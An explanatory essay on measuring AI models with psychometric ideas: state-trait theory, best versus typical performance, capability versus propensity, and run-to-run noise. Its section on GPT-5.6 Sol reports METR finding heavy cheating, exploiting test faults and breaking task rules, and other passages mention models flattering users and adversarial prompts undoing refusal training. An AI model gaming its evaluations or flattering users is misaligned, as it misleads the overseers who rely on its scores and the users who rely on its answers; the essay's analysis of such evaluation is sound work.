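*Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory* explains that the theory divides the true score of classical test theory into a trait and a state residual. An exam may make everyone more anxious, and it may also affect one student far more than another. *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible* points out that the state residual contains both effects when the researcher neither controls nor knows the situations.

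*Analyzing latent state-trait and multiple-indicator latent growth curve models* states that the trait, the state residual and the error are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the scores. In Steyer's theory, consistency is the share of this variance that comes from the trait, and occasion specificity is the share that comes from the state residual. Reliability is the sum of the two.

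Suppose that an anxiety questionnaire has a consistency of 0.50, an occasion specificity of 0.30 and an error share of 0.20. A surgeon who wants to know how anxious the patients are this morning can rely on a reliability of 0.80. A researcher who wants to know how anxious the same patients are in general has to count the state residual as error as well, which leaves only 0.50. The researcher can improve on this, but the way of adding measurements matters:

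| Design | Trait | State residual | Error | Reliability for the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test on one occasion | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Four equivalent tests on one occasion | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| One test on each of four occasions | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Four tests on one morning reduce the error but not the state residual, because the operation is equally close for all four. Even with unlimited tests that morning, the coefficient could not exceed 0.50/0.80, or 0.63. Testing on four separate occasions also reduces the state residual, which raises the coefficient to 0.50/0.625 = 0.80.

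The trait cancels out when one occasion's scores are subtracted from another's. The differences have a variance of 2 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.20 = 1.00, of which 0.60 is real change in people's states and 0.40 is error, so the change scores have a reliability of 0.60.

To estimate these shares, the researcher needs at least two measures on each occasion. If everyone takes two equivalent versions of the questionnaire every time, two scores from the same occasion correlate at 0.80 because they share the trait and the state residual. Scores from different occasions correlate at 0.50 because they share only the trait. The difference, 0.30, is the occasion specificity. With only one score per occasion, the researcher can't tell the state residual from the error.

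Heo and colleagues used simulated data to test what can go wrong in that case. They analysed the data with two models. One used two indicators per occasion, and the other used the average of the two and assumed that situations had no effect. Both models recovered the true reliability when situations had no effect. When situations accounted for 40% of each indicator's variance, the second model underestimated reliability by about half because it counted the state residual as error.

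### The person at a time

The original theory treats the person who takes the fourth test as the same person who took the first. Geiser, Steyer and colleagues (2015) revised this assumption in *A theory of states and traits*. They start from the facts that observations contain error, take place in some situation, use a particular method and concern someone with a past. Because of that past, they attribute states and traits to a "person-at-time-t" instead of to a person for life.

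A patient tested in March and again in June has had three more months of experiences, perhaps including therapy or a bereavement. The June trait is the expected score of the person as they are in June, over the situations they might then be in. It may equal the March trait, but the definitions no longer require it to.

A change in someone's score can therefore have three sources, which *Using Multigroup-Multiphase Latent State-Trait Models to Study Treatment-Induced Changes* lists as long-term trait change, short-term fluctuation in the state, and random error. If a patient is less anxious at one visit after therapy, the therapy may have changed the trait, or the patient may have had a good day. A therapist needs several visits before and after the treatment to separate the two. In Heo and colleagues' model, the trait can change at one rate up to some point and at another rate afterward,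 as it might when a treatment begins.

The revised definitions also make traits specific to a method. *Longitudinal relation between state-trait maternal irritability and harsh parenting* illustrates why. The study measured mothers' irritability repeatedly, using four indicators. A model with a single trait behind all four fitted the data poorly, while a model with a separate trait for each fitted well. The traits accounted for about 32% to 45% of the variance in the items.

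### The Chameleon study

Harry and colleagues applied latent state-trait theory to online text using Chameleon, a dataset of human writing. For each of 1,667 Reddit users, they took three posts from three different communities. Two programs extracted psychological features from each post, one by matching its words against dictionaries and the other by using OpenAI's GPT-4o to look for patterns. GPT-4o then answered 171 questionnaire items as if it were the post's author, which produced 26 scores for personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk.

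The Chameleon study attributed 72% to 74% of the variance to differences within people and 26% to 28% to differences between them. Harry and colleagues concluded that context shapes people's expressed psychology two to three times as much as stable differences do.

But variance within persons includes error. The study labels all of this variance occasion specificity, whereas Steyer's definition excludes error. In the anxiety example, half the variance is within persons, but the state accounts for only 30%.

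Harry and colleagues gave three reasons to think that they had found more than noise. The shares were almost the same for all 26 scores and similar for the two extraction methods. Posts from different communities also differed in the expected ways, with signs of more neuroticism in a forum for people with suicidal thoughts and more concern with achievement in one about personal finance.

Uniform shares are weak evidence, because noise can produce them too. Suppose that every score is random, with a variance of 1, and that users do not differ at all. The average of a user's three posts still varies by chance, with a variance of 1/3. Dividing this by itself plus the variance within users gives:

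(1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.25

This kind of calculation would give about 25% for any score and any extraction method. The published shares for single scores range from 25% to 31%. Harry and colleagues acknowledged that sampling error inflated the between-person figure and described 26% as a likely upper bound.

Two of them have since reanalysed the data. In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) write that the original figure was obtained "without removing measurement noise". Correcting for having only three posts per user lowered the between-person share for the five main personality traits to about 1%. Nearly all the variance is therefore within persons, but the correction does not separate states from noise.

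The low agreement between the extraction methods suggests that much of the variation is noise. Both methods score the same post, so they should pick up the same trait and the same state, yet their scores for the same attribute correlate at only 0.06 on average. If the methods were equally good measures of that attribute, trait and state together would account for 6% of the variance in each. Harry and colleagues put more weight on the similarity of whole profiles, which correlate at 0.71 on average. But the published formula uses unnormalised scores, and the questionnaires have different ranges and typical answers, so the profiles of two unrelated posts might also correlate highly. The differences between communities are better evidence that some of the variation reflects states, but they don't show how much.

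### What a state could be in a language model

Frozen weights do not get tired or nervous, and they do not learn between calls. The model has access to an earlier exchange only if the software includes it in the new request. If a state must build up inside its bearer and later fade, frozen weights can't have one.

In latent state-trait theory, a latent state is a person's expected score in a specific situation (Bader, Columbus and colleagues, *Developing, evaluating, and interpreting personality state measures*). For a language model, the weights can stand in for the person and the text in the context window for the situation. The context window holds all the text the model processes when it produces its next word, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. The latent state is then the model's average score over many responses to the same text, and the error is the variation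 among those responses, which mostly comes from random sampling. The trait is the average over all the contexts that the claim covers.

This part of the analogy works better for models than for people. Nobody can repeat the morning of an operation, so a patient's latent state remains hypothetical, and the researcher needs two questionnaires to estimate how much of the variance it explains. An evaluator can send a model the same text a hundred times and estimate the average directly. The evaluator can also send that text to several models, to separate the situation's effect on all of them from the way one model reacts to it.

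A few lines of text can change a model's answers as much as a strong emotion might change a person's. Harry and Feng had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, play Black American adults rating advertisements for a clinical trial. Some prompts included a line that began "Right now, this person's salient concern is" and described wariness towards medical institutions, while others described a different concern. Among the 479 simulated people who, by chance, answered under both kinds of prompt, wariness lowered ratings of an advertisement's appeal by an average of 1.76 points on a five-point scale, and willingness to recommend the trial by 2.44 points.

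The same model can also appear to have very stable traits. When Harry and Feng gave each simulated Reddit user a fixed profile, differences between users accounted for about 91% of the variance in personality scores, compared with about 1% for real users. The weights were the same for every simulated user, so the trait-like behaviour came from the profiles, which the software repeated in every call.

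Harry and colleagues' earlier experiment gives less information about states. They put 127 questions to each of three language models, once without a psychological profile and once with each of six profiles. Adding any profile changed the responses by about 21% on a measure of similarity in meaning, but the responses were much the same across the six profiles. Harry and colleagues call the models "state-blind", meaning that they fail to adapt to a user's state. However, the researchers instructed the models to answer as the person in the profile, so the experiment tested role-play more than sensitivity to a user. They also collected only one response per combination, so some of the 21% may be ordinary variation between answers to the same prompt.

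Testing a person on another day almost always means testing them in another situation, but a model with frozen weights can be tested in the same situation on different days. Suppose a model evaluation has the same variance shares as the anxiety questionnaire, with contexts in place of occasions. If the evaluator sends the same text on four different days, the state residual is the same every time, and the reliability for the trait is 0.59. To reach 0.80, the evaluator has to use four different contexts, and could run them all in the same minute.

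Evaluators also have to choose the contexts. Fleeson could sample situations from his participants' daily lives, but a model's situations depend on how people use it. The same weights may serve as a coding assistant for one company and a companion for another. The model's average friendliness may differ between programming requests and late-night conversations, and neither average is its trait until someone specifies the range of contexts the trait should cover. This is a reason to be cautious about personality and value tests that question a model in an otherwise empty conversation.

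### Memory and long conversations

Many products save notes from earlier conversations and insert some of them into later prompts. The model's weights process these notes like any other text. But the behavior of the product as a whole now depends on its history, so two copies that started out identical may behave differently after a month with different users. The "person at a time" of the 2015 revision fits such a system better than it fits the weights.

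Psychologists can usually rely on duration and cause to give the same verdict, since what lasts for years also tends to belong to the person. In a language model they can come apart. An operator may place the same instruction, called a system prompt, at the start of every conversation for years, although it is no part of the weights. Whether its effect is a trait or a state depends on the object of measurement:

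| Source of the behaviour | How long it lasts | If the object is the weights | If the object is the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | until someone changes them | trait | trait |
| System prompt | as long as the operator keeps it | state | trait |
| Stored memory | until the software or a user edits it | state | trait that can change with experience |
| Current conversation | until it ends | state | state |
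| Random sampling | one response | error | error |

A state may exist inside a model as well as in text. Harry and Feng mention a method by Wei and colleagues that steers persona-related neurons depending on the situation. An evaluator who saved only the prompt would have no record of such a state.

Long conversations come closest to the human case. Harry and Feng cite a study by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues in which observers saw less of a model's assigned persona as the conversation went on. The effect resembles fatigue, except that rest would not reverse it. If the software keeps the text and settings unchanged overnight, the model resumes from the same state. Starting a new conversation removes the effect at once. An evaluator can also copy the old conversation at its fiftieth turn and continue it in a hundred different ways.

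Software can also discard part of a state mid-task, as the ARC-AGI-3 harness did with GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. Sol's gain from OpenAI's memory settings comes partly from a difference in state if the claim is about the weights alone, but if the claim is about the system, the gain is an improvement in the system's ability to keep track of what it is doing.

Turns in a conversation are not separate occasions in the way four days of anxiety ratings might be. Each turn includes much of the earlier text, so an early misunderstanding can affect every later answer. Averaging reduces the state residual by the full amount only if the residuals are uncorrelated across occasions. Twenty turns from one conversation may therefore give less information about a model's trait than single turns from five unrelated conversations.

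It is also harder to tell when a model is in a new situation than when a person is. A person facing an operation is in much the same situation whether the nurse says "surgery" or "procedure". In Harry and Feng's clinical-trial study, adding one neutral sentence about the advertisement's theme reversed five of the six effects they were examining, even though the simulated person and the advertisement stayed the same. An evaluator could treat that sentence as part of the situation, which would make the reversal a change of state, or treat it as incidental wording and count the reversal as error.

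A person is in only one situation at a time, so a name and a time are normally enough to identify whose state someone is measuring. The same weights can be used in thousands of conversations at once and be in a different state in each. To identify the bearer of a model's state, an evaluator needs the weights and the full context, including any stored memory. The date matters only if the provider has changed the weights behind the model's name.

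## What a model can do and what it usually does

An evaluator who has named the object of measurement and listed the conditions still has to choose which number to report. ARC Prize published twelve scores for GPT-6 Astra, of which the best was 99.9%, the average 71.5% and the worst 17.5%. Someone who asks what Astra can do on these games wants the best score, and someone who asks how it usually does wants something like the average. A customer who needs a guarantee has to look at the worst score.

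### Maximum and typical performance

Cronbach drew this distinction in his textbook *Essentials of Psychological Testing* (1949), long before generalizability theory. Tests of maximum performance show how well people can do when they try their hardest. In an arithmetic exam, the examiner explains the questions, keeps the room quiet and asks for full effort, because a careless candidate would score below their ability. Some clinical examiners add a separate test to check for effort. Tests of typical performance, such as personality questionnaires, show what people usually do, and trying hard doesn't make the results more accurate. A job applicant who tries to score well on an honesty questionnaire gives a less accurate picture than one who simply answers it.

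The same job can supply both kinds of score. A cashier who knows that a manager is timing her for five minutes will probably work faster than usual. Her speed in those five minutes shows how fast she can work in a rush, while her average over a month is a better guide to how many tills to open. Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, applied Cronbach's distinction to hiring tests, where motivation matters as well as ability.

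Generalizability theory defines the universe score as an average, so it suits claims about typical performance. When a claim is about best performance, the errors don't cancel out. Suppose a model scores 40%, 60% and 80% with three prompts, and chance plays no part. The scores differ from the model's average by −20, 0 and +20 points, which cancel out, but they differ from its best score by −40, −20 and 0. Averaging over more prompts would not remove that shortfall, because prompts that score below the best pull the average down.

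### The argument that capability belongs to the model

People who talk about a model's capabilities usually have the best case in mind. This suggests an argument that the prompt and the software are no part of what a capability score describes:

1. A capability is what a model would do if someone properly prompted and equipped it.
2. That conditional is true or false of the weights, whatever prompt the evaluator used.
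3. So a low score under a poor prompt is an error about the model.

A car's top speed works in this way. Nobody revises it after timing the car in a traffic jam.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the function that its weights and architecture compute. They count the prompt, the sampling settings and the scaffold as background conditions. On their analysis, a model has a capability if, under at least one set of these conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries.

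A model "tries" to do a task, in this sense, if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. This doesn't require intentions. Harding and Sharadin need the clause about trying because a model can give a right answer without doing the task. Suppose a prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but it hasn't added the numbers.

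They propose a behavioural test for such cases. An output counts as an attempt at addition if it changes when the numbers change but not when only the wording changes. If the model still answers 57 after the evaluator replaces 23 with 24, it was following the instruction to say 57. The evaluator asks the model many questions under several sets of conditions and discards the outputs that fail this test. The model has the capability if the remaining outputs are reliably correct under at least one set of conditions.

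This distinction fits how people already talk about safety training. A model trained to refuse requests for hate speech will produce it far less often, but an adversarial prompt or a little further training can make the model produce it again. Harding and Sharadin conclude that the training mostly leaves the capability intact and changes how often the model tries. They recommend reporting a model's propensity to try as a separate measurement when people care how often it will do something in practice.

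If the training worked perfectly, it would pose a problem for Harding and Sharadin's account. If no prompt could ever get the model to attempt hate speech, most people would say it had lost the ability, but it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. To fix this, they suggest requiring that some action practically available to the model would lead to success. For a model that only writes text, they measure availability by how probable the relevant outputs are.

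### What counts as proper equipment

Suppose a model can't multiply two thirty-digit numbers unaided, but gets every answer right once it can call a calculator. Its answers change when the numbers change but not when the question is reworded, so it passes the behavioural test for multiplication. The test doesn't settle whether the ability belongs to the model or to the model with a calculator.

Harding and Sharadin draw the boundary between a model and its background conditions by convention. If evaluators hold some feature of the software fixed in all their evaluations, it makes sense to treat it as part of the model, and if they vary it, it is a background condition. They add that especially complex scaffolding creates a new model. This works for a leaderboard with a single set of rules. It also means that the calculator would become part of the model if everyone always supplied one, even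 though the weights would be unchanged.

A more direct check is to run a much weaker model with the same scaffold. If it scores just as well, the scaffold is supplying most of the ability. If it gains little from the scaffold, the stronger model must be contributing an ability that the scaffold only lets it use. The memory features in ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness seem to help in this second way, since they carry forward the model's own earlier work.

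A prompt can supply an ability too. If an evaluator pasted in a complete grammar of a language that was missing from the training data, and the model then translated the language, the model would have shown that it can learn a language from a grammar, but it would be misleading to report that it already knew the language.

If a model can succeed under some prompt, that remains true even when an evaluator chooses a bad one. But whether it is true depends on which prompts and tools count. Harding and Sharadin allow for this by distinguishing a generic ability from one specific to a deployment. Suppose a provider puts a perfect content filter after the model, so that no harmful text reaches a user. The model can still produce such text, but the product can't supply it. A customer needs to know what the product can do, while someone worried about theft of the weights needs to know what the model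 can do.

A capability claim needs its own universe of generalization, the set of conditions that the claim covers. The evaluator looks for the model's best result under those conditions rather than its average. A low score from a poor prompt understates the model's capability only if those conditions include a better prompt.

### Whether fine-tuning reveals the same model

Evaluators sometimes fine-tune a model, or train it further on a small set of examples, to see whether it has an ability that prompting does not reveal. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so if "model" means one fixed set of weights, the evaluator is now testing a different model. Harding and Sharadin accept this consequence.

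They still count success after further training as indirect evidence about the original model. If the further training takes very little computing power compared with the original training, the model probably had the ability already. They suggest that the amount of computing needed could measure how hard an ability is to bring out.

The longer a model is fine-tuned, the weaker the inference from a higher score to an ability it already had. A few dozen examples of a question format can't teach a model much chemistry, so a sudden jump in its chemistry score suggests that it already had the knowledge. After millions of worked chemistry problems, the same jump might only show that the model learned from the extra training. There is no sharp line between these cases, so an evaluator who reports a score after fine-tuning should also report the amount of training.

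This distinction hardly matters for some decisions. A developer that publishes its model's weights has to consider what other people could turn the model into with a little further training. The relevant object is then the original model together with every version that can be made from it with a given amount of training.

### Why the best score is a lower bound

Nobody can try every prompt, so the best score an evaluator finds is a lower bound on the best score the model can get, and more searching can only raise that bound. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two memory settings.

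Even the lower bound can be too high, because picking the highest of several noisy scores exaggerates it. Suppose a model's real success rate is 60% under each of twelve prompts, and every measured rate has a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the twelve measured rates will average about 63.3%. Choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and then scoring it on a fresh set avoids this bias.

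Repeated attempts cause a bigger distortion. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, it has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts and a 99% chance in a hundred. A coding tool that can check its own answers may benefit from a hundred attempts, and its developer can fairly report the 99% figure for the tool. But at least one success in many attempts doesn't work as a definition of capability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every word fragment at random. It has some chance of producing any text, so with unlimited attempts it would "solve" every problem. This is why they require reliable success under one set of conditions.

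Showing that a model cannot do something is much harder than showing that it can. One condition under which the model reliably succeeds is enough to show that it can. A failure shows only that the evaluators didn't find such a condition, and how strong that evidence is depends on how thoroughly they searched. Evaluators who report that a model lacks a dangerous ability should say how many prompts they tried, which tools they supplied and how much computing power they used.

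Harding and Sharadin argue that giving all models the same prompt can hold some back more than others, and that evaluators should look for the best conditions for each model. But a company may spend months tuning the prompt for its own model and an afternoon tuning one for a competitor's. Part of the gap between the models' best scores then comes from the difference in effort, so evaluators should put comparable effort into finding a prompt for each model, even if the prompts differ.

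### Tendencies

Best-case performance has little meaning when an evaluation measures a tendency. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "propensities" for systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour, such as biases or personality-like traits. More of a capability never hurts, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity.

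Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so to maximise its expected winnings, a model should take the 50% chance of $30. A reckless model that goes for the $500 and an overcautious one that takes the safe $10 both fail, even if they can calculate the expected values.

The standard formula for capabilities gives the probability of success as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The probability keeps rising as θ rises. For propensities, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves:

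P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − lower limit)) × σ(a(upper limit − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and A scales the curve so that its peak is 1. The curve is also steeper when the limits are close together. For the gamble, the limits are −3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With a starting steepness of 1, a model at −1, midway between the limits, succeeds almost every time. A model at 1 succeeds about half the time, and one at 3 about 4%.

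To test the method, they prompted models from six families towards one end of a scale or the other. They made the questions easy so that failures would reflect the tendency rather than a lack of ability. The tendencies they estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks they had held back. Tendencies and capabilities together predicted success better than either did alone.

The experiment also shows why measuring a model's maximum recklessness would be useless here. If a prompt can make a model more reckless or more cautious, searching for its most reckless behaviour will mainly show how well the prompt works. Judging whether the model is reckless requires its average behaviour across the prompts and tasks it will be given in use.

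That average depends on how common each condition is. Suppose a model flatters users in 1% of programming requests and 20% of conversations about personal problems. If 90% of its use is programming and the rest is personal problems, the overall rate is 2.9%, and if the two uses are equally common, it is 10.5%.

Test writers do not always aim for a realistic mix of situations. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides questions for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to need for power, with ten contexts for each. The contexts draw on high-risk situations such as financial advice and cybersecurity. An average over them would show how a model tends to act when the stakes are high, which may differ from how it acts in ordinary situations. The materials are at an early stage. When a language model rated the questions, its range for the propensity matched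 the intended one exactly for only 30.5% of them, though it came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. Romero and colleagues note that this check doesn't estimate any AI system's propensity.

The worst case matters when a single failure would be serious. An attacker who searches for a prompt that gets harmful instructions out of a model is looking for the worst case of the model's tendency to refuse. The same search finds the best case of its ability to write the instructions, so one number can describe both.

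### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Best and typical performance are hardest to separate when a model's tendencies affect a test of its capabilities. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR summarises a model's performance as a 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns readers not to mistake this for how long the model can keep running. The software task set, which METR (2026) had introduced in January, contains 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more.

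In its evaluation of Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same type of scaffold. By cheating, METR means raising the score by exploiting faults in the test or breaking a task's rules instead of solving the task as intended. The time horizon then depended on how METR counted those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | What the figure describes |
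|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | how often Sol does the task honestly |
| Leave out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | how often Sol succeeds when it doesn't cheat |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given | how often Sol gets a passing result by any means |

METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It usually counts cheating as failure, which puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A score of over 270 hours would put Sol ahead of both, so the scoring rule determines its rank as well as its score.

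Leaving out the cheating runs is closest to Harding and Sharadin's procedure, because cheating is not an attempt at the task in their sense. But they warn that the result becomes less trustworthy as the evaluator discards more outputs. This happened to METR's result, which had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks and has an interval whose upper end is almost 900 times its lower end.

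The runs left after excluding cheating may also be a biased sample. Imagine 100 runs on long tasks, with 30 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 40 cases of cheating. The success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator excludes it and 70% if it counts as success. Without cheating, the model would have scored 30% if it had failed all 40 of those runs and 70% if it had succeeded on all of them. The 50% figure is right only if it would have succeeded on half of them, and a model might well cheat more on tasks it can't solve.

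On this reading, Sol's capability could lie roughly anywhere between METR's lowest and highest figures, before allowing for chance. Based on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, METR judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, which counts against the top of the range. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

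A company that wants Sol to write software under similar instructions should pay most attention to the 11.3-hour figure, because a run that cheats leaves the work undone even if the model could have completed it. The figure is less suitable for judging whether Sol could automate AI research, one of the questions METR was trying to answer. Counting every cheating run as a failure could understate that danger, because a better prompt might get the model to do the same tasks honestly. METR believes that the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats.

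A model's rate of cheating is a separate result from its time horizon, and a buyer would want to see the two together. The rate describes a tendency, so evaluators need to average it over realistic conditions. If an evaluator includes it in a single capability score, a capable model that often cheats can get the same score as a less capable, honest one.

METR has since updated its tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Longer tasks should help measure time horizons that were too long for the old set, but evaluators will still have to decide how to count a run that cheats.

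Even an undisputed time horizon could be a poor guide to everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He relies on data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. The difference between best and typical performance may explain part of the gap. But real tasks are also messier than the benchmark's and differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap that difference explains.

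## Repeated runs and reworded prompts

Repeating a test without changing anything often gives a slightly different score, and rewording the instructions may change it again. Evaluators usually treat both differences as error and try to remove them by averaging. For some claims, averaging over runs helps much less than they might expect, and for others the differences are part of what the score should describe.

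### Prediction noise and question noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of noise in a benchmark score. Prediction noise arises because a model gives different answers to the same question. Data noise, or question noise, arises because the benchmark contains these questions and not another, equally good set. If A is the result of one attempt at question x (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), the law of total variance splits the variance of A in two:

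Var(A) = Var(E[A | x]) + E[Var(A | x)]

The first term is the question variance, which measures how much the model's success rate differs across questions. The second is the prediction variance, which is the variance between attempts at the same question, averaged over all questions.

Suppose a model solves half the questions 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, so its average is 50%. Each success rate is 0.4 from the average, so the question variance is 0.4² = 0.16. An attempt that passes with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), so the prediction variance is 0.09 for both kinds of question. The total variance is 0.25. With 100 questions and one attempt at each, the score has a standard error of √(0.25/100), or 5 points. Unlimited attempts at each question would remove the prediction variance and reduce the standard error to √(0.16/100), or 4 points.

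If a claim covers only those 100 questions, the question variance adds no error, and the standard error of a single run is √(0.09/100), or 3 points. Wang's examples of such fixed sets are a driving test with published questions and a list of important unsolved problems. Most benchmarks sample a larger set of questions, so Wang objects when their designers base confidence intervals on repeated runs alone.

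Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token, does not necessarily make a score more precise. Suppose the model in the example now always gives its most likely answer, which is right for the easy half and wrong for the hard half. The prediction variance falls to zero, but the success rates become 100% and 0%, so the question variance rises to 0.25 and the total stays the same. Wang found a similar pattern when comparing models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Prediction noise made up most of the total at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise did at 0.2, but the total hardly changed.

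Comparing two models question by question removes much of the question noise, because an easy question raises both scores. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if the evaluator treats their scores as unrelated. A paired comparison lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4. In most of the paired comparisons that Wang examined, prediction noise was larger than question noise, so averaging over attempts was well worth the extra runs.

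### Different answers at temperature zero

The same prompt often produces different text on repeated runs, even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most probable next token. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. If a machine keeps only three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it gets 100, because each 0.4 is lost in the rounding. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101.

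Runs differ because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Rounding alone does not explain the differences. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test that repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics processor and gets identical results every time. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the processor divides its sums differently for different batch sizes, and that the small discrepancies then spread through the layers of the model. If two candidate tokens are nearly tied, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes, a difference in the last digits can change which one ranks higher. Every later token then follows from a different text. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, other people's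 requests can also affect which part a token goes through, according to *DiFR* (2025).

According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee identical results, because the seed only controls random sampling. Thinking Machines Lab has published routines that give the same result whatever else is in the batch, and according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), the makers of serving software have begun to adopt them. These routines guarantee identical results only on the same hardware and software. Yuan and colleagues (2025), cited in *Same Probe*, found that the type and number of processors and the numerical precision changed the accuracy of reasoning models even without random sampling.

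Outside testers have no record of server load, which is a facet of their measurements. The variation it causes counts as error for almost any claim about a model, since few people want to know only how well the model does when its provider's servers are quiet. Repeated runs can reveal this error, but requests sent within the same minute may understate it because they may all run under similar conditions.

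### A ceiling on what repetition can buy

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much repetition improves a coding score. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, with two prompts and five runs of each combination, and LeetCode's own software judged the 15,840 answers. For a score based on N problems with R runs each, the variance is:

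variance of the score = (question variance + prediction variance / R) / N

More runs reduce only the prediction variance. The most that repetition can do is therefore to divide the variance of a single-run score by:

ceiling = 1 + prediction variance / question variance

For the model that succeeds 90% or 10% of the time, the ceiling is 1 + 0.09/0.16 = 1.56. Zhou and colleagues also report the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between problems. It is the reciprocal of the ceiling, or 0.64 in this example.

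In the study, intraclass correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 and ceilings from 1.05 to 1.71, with a median ceiling of 1.34. These figures exclude two models that the researchers could not test under consistent settings. Even unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that would benefit most. Repetition had little variation to average out because, on average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

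Some evaluators treat five runs on 99 problems as 495 independent results. The median confidence interval calculated this way was about half the correct width for a claim about new problems, and about twice the correct width for a claim about these 99. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs on the leaderboard could not be reliably ranked.

Wang's finding that prediction noise usually dominates need not contradict this, because the two studies measured different kinds of error. Wang mostly compared two models on the same questions, so the shared difficulty of the questions cancels out. Zhou and colleagues' ceiling applies when a single model's score is used to estimate how it would do on other problems, so the difficulty of the sample fully affects the estimate. In generalizability theory, Wang's comparisons involve relative error and the ceiling involves absolute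 error. Repetition may therefore help show which model is better but add little information about how well either would do on other problems.

The ceiling is also specific to this test. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 for most models, below the usual range for studies that sample many solutions, and a higher temperature would probably leave more variance for repetition to remove. A benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty would also have a higher ceiling. If new problems are free, it is best to spend the budget on one run of as many problems as possible. Repetition becomes worthwhile once writing and checking a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a model answer. Even an evaluator who can afford plenty of problems needs at least two runs on some of them to separate prediction variance from question variance.

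### Consistency as an attribute

A customer who asks an airline's AI agent for a refund gets one answer, and if that answer is wrong, the agent's average over a hundred identical requests doesn't help them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures consistency between runs as an attribute of the agent. In its example, the agent approves the same refund request three times out of five and denies it twice, under the same policy.

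Their outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if every task is a coin toss. Multiplying out the square gives:

outcome consistency = 1 − 4 × average of p(1 − p)

The average of p(1 − p) is the prediction variance. Wang therefore wants to remove by averaging the same quantity that Rabanser and colleagues report, on a different scale, as a finding.

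Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly on this measure. Suppose one always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, while another has a 60% chance on every task. The first has a consistency of 1 and the second has a consistency of 0.04. Over five attempts at a task, the unpredictable agent succeeds at least once 99% of the time but succeeds every time only 8% of the time. For the predictable agent, both figures are 60%. The predictable agent's owner can find out which tasks it fails and give those to someone else.

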